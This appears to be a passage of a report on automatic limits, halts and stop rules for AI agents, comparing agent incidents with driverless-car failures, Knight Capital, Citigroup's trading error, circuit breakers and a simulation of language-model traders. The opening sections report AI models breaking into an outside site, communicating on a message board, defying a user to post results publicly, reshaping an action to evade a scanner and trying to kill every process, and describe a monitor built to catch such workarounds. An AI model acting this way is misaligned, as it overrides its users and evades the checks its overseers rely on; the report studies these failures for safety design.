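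Fast stops depend on someone, or something, recognising the problem, and people can fail to do so. According to OpenAI's account, its models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On several earlier occasions, including in late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board to communicate, and had decided not to halt the work or report it to senior staff. An automatic halt would have taken that decision away from the team, but only if someone had thought to set it to trigger when agents used the message board. TechTarget mentions another case in which a Claude model's unauthorised access to an outside organisation went unnoticed for months, so a 35-second halt would have made no difference.

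### A stronger model that gave up less easily

Greater capability does not by itself reduce a model's need for outside limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one evaluation, the user told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The restrictions on its environment blocked it at first, but after an hour it found a way past them. Earlier models were safer here because they were less persistent and gave up at the same step. A limit on time or attempts would have imposed some of the same restraint, and thirty minutes would have been short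 enough. However, the model was meant to work for hours or days, so a limit that short on the whole run would have made it useless. The limit would have to apply to attempts at one blocked action, and the software would need to detect that they were attempts at the same thing.

In one case, a scanner blocked a model's action, and the model changed the action's form so that the scanner no longer detected it. A rule that halts the agent after three blocks in a row, like the one in Claude Code, would not have fired, because there was only one block.

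OpenAI paused access and worked on both the model and its safeguards. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, pauses the session if the model seems to be working around a restriction, and lets the user continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity.

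This is reasonable evidence that the monitor helps, although it relies on judgement and is far from crude. OpenAI hasn't published how often the monitor pauses work that has nothing wrong with it. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has kept tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

In one of the low-severity misses, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine when its commands hung. By luck, the kill command timed out before it ran.

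### When stopping is the harmful action

So far, stopping has done no harm beyond the lost work, but that holds only if the system has a safe state, a condition it can remain in without doing further harm. Self-driving car engineers call this a minimal risk condition. SAE International, which sets standards for the industry, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The safest place for a car to stop depends on where it is and what has just happened.

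On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. According to Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

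The car's designers had good reasons for the manoeuvre. After a scrape with another vehicle, a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause a second crash or block an ambulance, so it is usually better to pull over. Any movement is dangerous with a person underneath, but the software had misidentified the situation as one where the rule to pull over was right.

A cruder rule would have prevented the second injury by keeping the car still after any collision until a person had checked the scene. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the next month so that they would remain stationary after crashes of this kind. Better perception would also have prevented the injury, without leaving cars in the road after every minor scrape. The crude rule can also create danger, for example by keeping a car on a railway line. No single rule about where to stop is safe in every case, and choosing a place takes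 the kind of judgement that a crude limit is supposed to do without.

Software agents have the same difficulty in a milder form. If a step counter stops an agent that is moving $10,000 between two accounts in a ledger after it has recorded the withdrawal but before it records the deposit, the books are wrong by $10,000. It would be safer to let the agent record the deposit or to cancel the withdrawal. Databases solve this problem for changes within one system by grouping them into a transaction that takes effect completely or not at all. The problem is harder when the steps involve outside parties, since an agent can't take back a payment to one company just because an order to another failed.

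The practical answer is to choose the stopping points before setting the limit. For example, a counter could check its ceiling only between invoices, with a much higher emergency ceiling that applies at any moment. Waiting until the end of an invoice would allow a few extra calls at most. The emergency ceiling might leave an invoice half-processed, but it would rarely fire, and only when continuing was probably worse.

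### Many machines stopping at once

Stopping may be safe for one machine but unsafe when many do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

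Waymo says its cars are designed to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm what its sensors detect before it moves on. The power cut produced a surge of these requests, the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked the streets.

Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so nobody waits. Each car's cautious rule works well at that rate. But if a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute while the cars follow the same rule, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

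Neither tests on single cars nor ordinary fleet statistics would reveal this. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each spend 0.1% of the time waiting for help, one car is waiting on average. If the waits were independent, the chance of ten or more cars waiting at a given moment would be about one in nine million. In a power cut the cars all wait for the same reason, so their waits are not independent and the calculation doesn't apply.

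More remote staff would have shortened the queue. A limit on how long a car may wait in a junction would have cleared some of the streets, but it would have risked sending cars forward unchecked. Waymo chose mainly to improve the cars' decisions, and announced an update that would give them data on regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Better judgement clearly does more than a tighter limit in this case, because the harm came from too much stopping.

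Companies that run many agents can create the same kind of queue. If a supplier's portal fails and 500 agents each pause to ask a person what to do, that person gets the same question 500 times. The software could detect the common cause and send one question for the whole fleet. It could also restart the agents a few at a time, so that they don't all call the portal as soon as it recovers.

OpenAI's Control Room is designed to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down, so that no run continues unwatched. A single fault there could halt a great many research jobs together. This is a good trade for research, because a model that produces no output does no harm, and the halt only wastes time and leaves computers idle. A hospital or a power company whose agents all depended on one such switch would need some other way of doing the work while the agents were off.

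### Rates and prevented harms

None of these cases shows how often accidents happen. Cyera's 65 deletions could have come from a million agent runs or a billion, and the risk per run would differ a thousandfold. The cases also can't show whether agents with limits have fewer accidents than agents without them, because reports rarely record how many other companies had the same limit and no accident.

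Incident reports also leave out nearly all the cases where a limit worked. If the accounting company had capped its agent at 200 calls, it would have ended up with a $670 bill and one unfinished ledger, and Mandiant would probably never have written about it. A collection of incidents therefore contains many missing or broken limits but very few that worked. False stops also go unreported, even if there are thousands, because each one takes up only an hour or two of somebody's time.

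Hindsight also makes the limits look better than they should. Once we know that the fault made 15,000 calls, we can pick a cap that would have stopped it with little loss. The company would have had to choose a cap beforehand, without knowing whether the next fault would be a loop, a deletion or something slower.

An operator can collect some of the missing evidence by logging every time a limit fires, along with the total number of runs. It can also let a random sample of the stopped runs continue in a copy of the system where they can't affect anything real. Runs that then finish the job correctly were false stops, while those that go on to make thousands more calls were rightly stopped.

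## Trading halts and order limits in automated markets

US stock exchanges have had automatic trading halts since 1988, and since 2011 US brokers have had to enforce limits on the orders their software sends. Many of the traders subject to these rules are programs that act faster than a person can check. Economists have detailed price records from days with halts and from the far more numerous days without them, so they can look for side effects that rarely appear in incident reports.

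In automated markets, order limits have a much better record than trading halts. An order limit blocks one firm's orders while everyone else keeps trading. A trading halt temporarily stops everyone from trading a particular stock, or all stocks.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

On 1 August 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, explains the error in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

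Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the code. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. A setting meant for the new software switched on the old code there, and without the counter, the server kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders were complete.

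Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of unwanted short sales (sales of shares it didn't own) in 74 others.

A crude limit could have stopped this persistent fault almost at once. The unwanted positions built up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the position had grown steadily and every dollar of it had lost the same amount, a connected limit would have had roughly these effects:

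| Limit on total position | Time until orders stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |

The account also held positions from other sources, so a hard $2 million limit might have stopped legitimate trading. But a limit 50 times looser would still have prevented about 98% of the loss.

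Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff later made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old code there too.

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the broker. The controls must also be designed to block orders that look mistaken in price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

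Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. According to the SEC, the first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An operator of AI agents could easily make the same mistake by testing its existing limits without checking whether any are missing. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

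### Citigroup's hard blocks and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, describes what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024).

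A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 for the index and displayed a total of −58,000,000, which happened to look right when the trader checked it. At 08:56 the software displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. A second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, explains in its own *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of these were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft blocks, without reading to the end of the list.

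| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at entry | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the bank a total of about £62 million.

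The automatic controls did far more than the people. One monitoring team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't pass them on. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and the team didn't email about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader was the first to notice the problem, at 09:07.

Citigroup also benefited because the algorithm carrying out the sale was spreading the order over the whole day. This gave the trader time to find the mistake before 1% of the $189 billion had been sold.

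Citigroup in London lacked the most important limit, a hard cap on the whole basket. It had a hard cap of $2 billion on each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had also capped the whole basket since 2013, and that hard cap was $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA concluded that the same cap in London would have cancelled the entire order. The cap didn't need to be tight, since $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell.

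Another limit had become too loose. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, Citigroup raised the price change that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new setting until after the accident. A temporary change to a limit should have an end date.

### Halts that backfired

Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for share prices. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) report in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that both halts were triggered on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and that the second came only seven minutes after trading resumed. Both were triggered again on 7 January, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. Regulators suspended the rule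 that day.

The US circuit breaker had worked in much the same way when it was first triggered, on 27 October 1997. The market reopened after a 30-minute halt, fell rapidly and reached the second threshold 24 minutes later, which closed it for the day. In both countries, the pauses didn't calm traders enough to prevent further falls. But prices might have kept falling without a halt, so these cases don't prove that the halts caused the later falls.

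Pauses in single stocks can also disrupt the pricing of funds that hold them. When US share prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in more than 450 stocks and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They couldn't do this reliably while trading in the funds or their holdings kept stopping, and some funds sold for much less than their holdings were worth.

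A pause that makes sense for one stock can therefore do harm when hundreds of pauses happen at once, much as Waymo's cautious rule did during the San Francisco power cut. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of an earlier US programme of single-stock halts, found that sharp price moves and the halts they triggered also affected related stocks that were still trading.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to avoid being trapped by it, and their sales push the price towards the threshold. This is called the magnet effect, and Chen and colleagues showed that it can arise even in a market that works well without halts.

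Their model has two investors who disagree about a stock. In the main example, an investor with accurate beliefs starts the day with 90% of the wealth, and the other investor is too pessimistic. Without a circuit breaker, the price S is a weighted average of the prices that would prevail if each were alone in the market:

1/S = w_A/S_A + w_B/S_B

Here w_A and w_B are the two investors' fractions of total wealth. S_A is the price with only the accurate investor in the market, and S_B is the lower price with only the pessimist. The accurate investor borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares.

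Now suppose the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls by 5%. An investor who had borrowed money couldn't sell during the closure, however bad the news, and might be unable to repay the loan. The accurate investor therefore must have no debt by the time the market closes, and the pessimist has to hold more shares. The pessimist will do this only at the price S_B, so the price at the threshold depends entirely on the pessimist's beliefs, even if the pessimist has very little wealth. Both investors foresee this, so the accurate investor starts selling before the price falls that far.

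A quarter of the way through the day, the circuit breaker lowers the price by up to 1.2%. Near the threshold, it raises volatility to 6% a day, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without it. Three-quarters of the way through, when a closure would be shorter, it lowers the price by at most 0.3% and volatility peaks at 4.5%. The circuit breaker makes daily price ranges above 6.5% less common but ranges between 4.5% and 6.5% more common.

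Chen and colleagues also warn regulators against using old price records to choose the threshold for a new halt. Those prices came from traders who had no halt to anticipate, so the records understate how often the new halt will be triggered. Operators who test a limit by replaying old agent logs may have the same problem if their agents can tell that the limit exists.

The 2017 model leaves out most of the reasons for having a halt, such as panic and faulty software. Its halt also lasts until the end of the day, whereas the first halt under US rules lasts 15 minutes. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more good when investors mainly speculate on mistaken beliefs, and more harm when they trade to share risk.

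The researchers also tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached a threshold, volatility rose faster and faster, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely. This matches the model's predictions, but a market that has already dropped by 6% would probably be volatile anyway, so the pattern is only moderate evidence that the circuit breaker was responsible.

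Chen advises setting the threshold for a trading halt according to how much prices normally move. China chose 5%, lower than the US threshold of 7%, although its share prices were more volatile. He also suggests looking for direct signs that the market has stopped working properly, instead of relying on price alone.

### Evidence in favour of halts

A threshold can also be too loose. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell 9.2% and largely recovered within the hour. The first threshold for a market-wide halt was then a 10% fall, so none was triggered. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have helped, and the thresholds were tightened.

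In theory, a trading halt can also contain a market run, in which investors who fear that others are about to sell try to sell first, as in a bank run. *Circuit breakers and market runs* models this effect, but also cites evidence from China and the US that a badly set halt may cause a run.

The US market-wide trading halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic began. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) studied trades and quotes around these halts and found that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Traders also held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is evidence against a magnet effect, where traders rush to trade before an expected halt. The WFE represents exchanges, which run the halts, so it isn't neutral.

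*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* concludes that trading halts helped to stabilise the market. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume also increased, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

After each of the first three halts, prices rose slightly and then closed even lower, according to the Westlaw Journal (2020). The pandemic was a good reason for shares to lose value, so these further falls don't mean the halts failed. But Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly beforehand, so the halts may have been unnecessary.

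Four halts within ten days, all from the same shock, can't show whether the magnet effect is common. Other evidence is mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite effect for limits on how far an individual stock's price can move in a day. The case for a market-wide halt is reasonable but much weaker than the case for a hard limit on a single firm's orders.

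### A simulated market of language-model traders

Many AI trading agents rely on the same few models and read the same news, so they may all sell at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated this with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each model first had to say what it would do with 300 shares in a large company after various price changes, with and without invented bad news from an unnamed source. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the news, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold on the news, they almost always sold all their shares. Without news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought.

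Up to 800 simulated agents then traded one stock for an hour. Each held 300 shares and followed the answers of one model. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, a delay that Wang and Saxena had measured in a popular open-source trading agent. The stock's true value was always $100. Other traders tried to buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price fell below that.

Under steady selling, the price settles roughly where these purchases match the sales, so it falls by about $1 for every 80 shares sold per second. Selling 220,000 shares in five minutes (733 a second) lowers the price by about $9.20, or 9.2%. Wang and Saxena used this as their version of the 2010 crash.

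The speed of selling can matter more than the amount. A program that sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. The price falls by 9.6% when 400 agents, who together own the same number of shares, sell nearly all of them in blocks of 300 within about four minutes of false news.

Wang and Saxena tested two controls that don't use a language model. The automatic halt blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

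| Condition | False news | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The two limits together removed nearly all of the harm the agents added. The hard limits alone worked less well against false news, because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. The market still crashed in 6% of those runs.

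Wang and Saxena also added the trading-pause rule that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The rule keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. With 200 or 400 agents, trading never paused in the 300 false-news runs, because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, the rule paused trading about twice per run and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

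**Changing the model.** In the 2010-sized crash, replacing DeepSeek with Luna helped as much as either limit. Luna agents didn't react to falling prices, so they didn't deepen the crash. But this advantage depended on the prompt. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five different investor personalities, 400 Luna agents deepened the crash to 12.7%, because those acting as momentum traders sold as the price fell. After the false news, Luna agents lowered the price by 9.6%, the same as DeepSeek agents.

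A model's apparent good judgement may also come from memory. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when shown a famous old hoax, but in 96% after Wang and Saxena changed one name in it. Faster decisions also made things worse. DeepSeek agents deepened the crash to 35.9% when they decided every minute instead of every four minutes.

The hard limits left each agent holding its shares. When Wang and Saxena instead made every agent sell after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their own thresholds. The bracket that would have helped the DX trading fleet also sells automatically, but the calculation of its benefit assumed that the extra sales wouldn't move prices. A stop-loss can therefore protect one small account but crash the price when hundreds of agents trading the same stock use one.

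The automatic halt also fired when nothing was wrong, about 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini. At ten minutes each, the halts would have frozen the Gemini agents for about 24 minutes of every calm hour, which few trading firms would accept. A looser trigger cut these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour and still protected well when combined with the hard limits.

The simulation's assumptions probably favour limits, because the price in the main tests always recovers to $100 and selling in a crash is always a mistake. Limits still helped when Wang and Saxena tested a permanent 8% fall in the stock's value, because without limits the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value.

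The agents also acted at about the same time. When each one instead decided on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after false news in only 13% of runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. The market was fairly thin, and a deeper one would take more agents to crash.

The prompts didn't mention trading halts, so the agents couldn't sell early to avoid one. The simulation is good evidence of how similar agents can make a crash worse, but it can't show whether AI traders would produce a magnet effect.

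Wang and Saxena also examined the published code of seven trading agents and found no stop-loss or position limit outside the model in any of them. None of that code could place real orders, so the missing limits do no harm until someone connects one of the agents to a brokerage account. That agent would then have fewer built-in safeguards than ordinary trading software. European rules, for example, require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

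### What applies to agents outside markets

The lessons about order limits apply almost unchanged to other agents, because they don't depend on prices or on how other traders react. Knight needed a limit that its software checked before each order. Citigroup needed a cap on the total as well as on each stock, just as Ray needed a cap on total transfers as well as on transfers to each recipient.

Halting a whole fleet of agents is harder to judge, because the benefit depends on what happens during the pause. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market with a burst of mistaken orders. The halt worked partly because the burst lasted a fixed time, some of which passed while trading was closed. A halt could help invoice agents in the same way if the supplier's portal recovers within a few minutes. It wouldn't have fixed Knight's fault, which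 would have started again as soon as trading resumed.

The magnet effect matters only if agents can see a halt coming and gain something by acting first. An invoice agent with its own ceiling of ten calls has little reason to rush. Agents that share one budget might rush, because each could try to finish its work before the others used up the money. The operator could avoid this by reserving part of the budget for each agent. None of the experiments on budget displays tested agents competing for a shared budget, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

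Halts are also easier to use in markets than in most other settings, because losses show up quickly in prices and stopping rarely leaves a trader with a half-finished task.

The result on automatic selling is also relevant to agents that don't trade. Some limits trigger another action, such as cancelling an order or switching suppliers. If 500 purchasing agents all cancel their orders when a supplier is a day late, they could turn a short delay into a serious shortage. An operator should test these automatic actions with the whole fleet.
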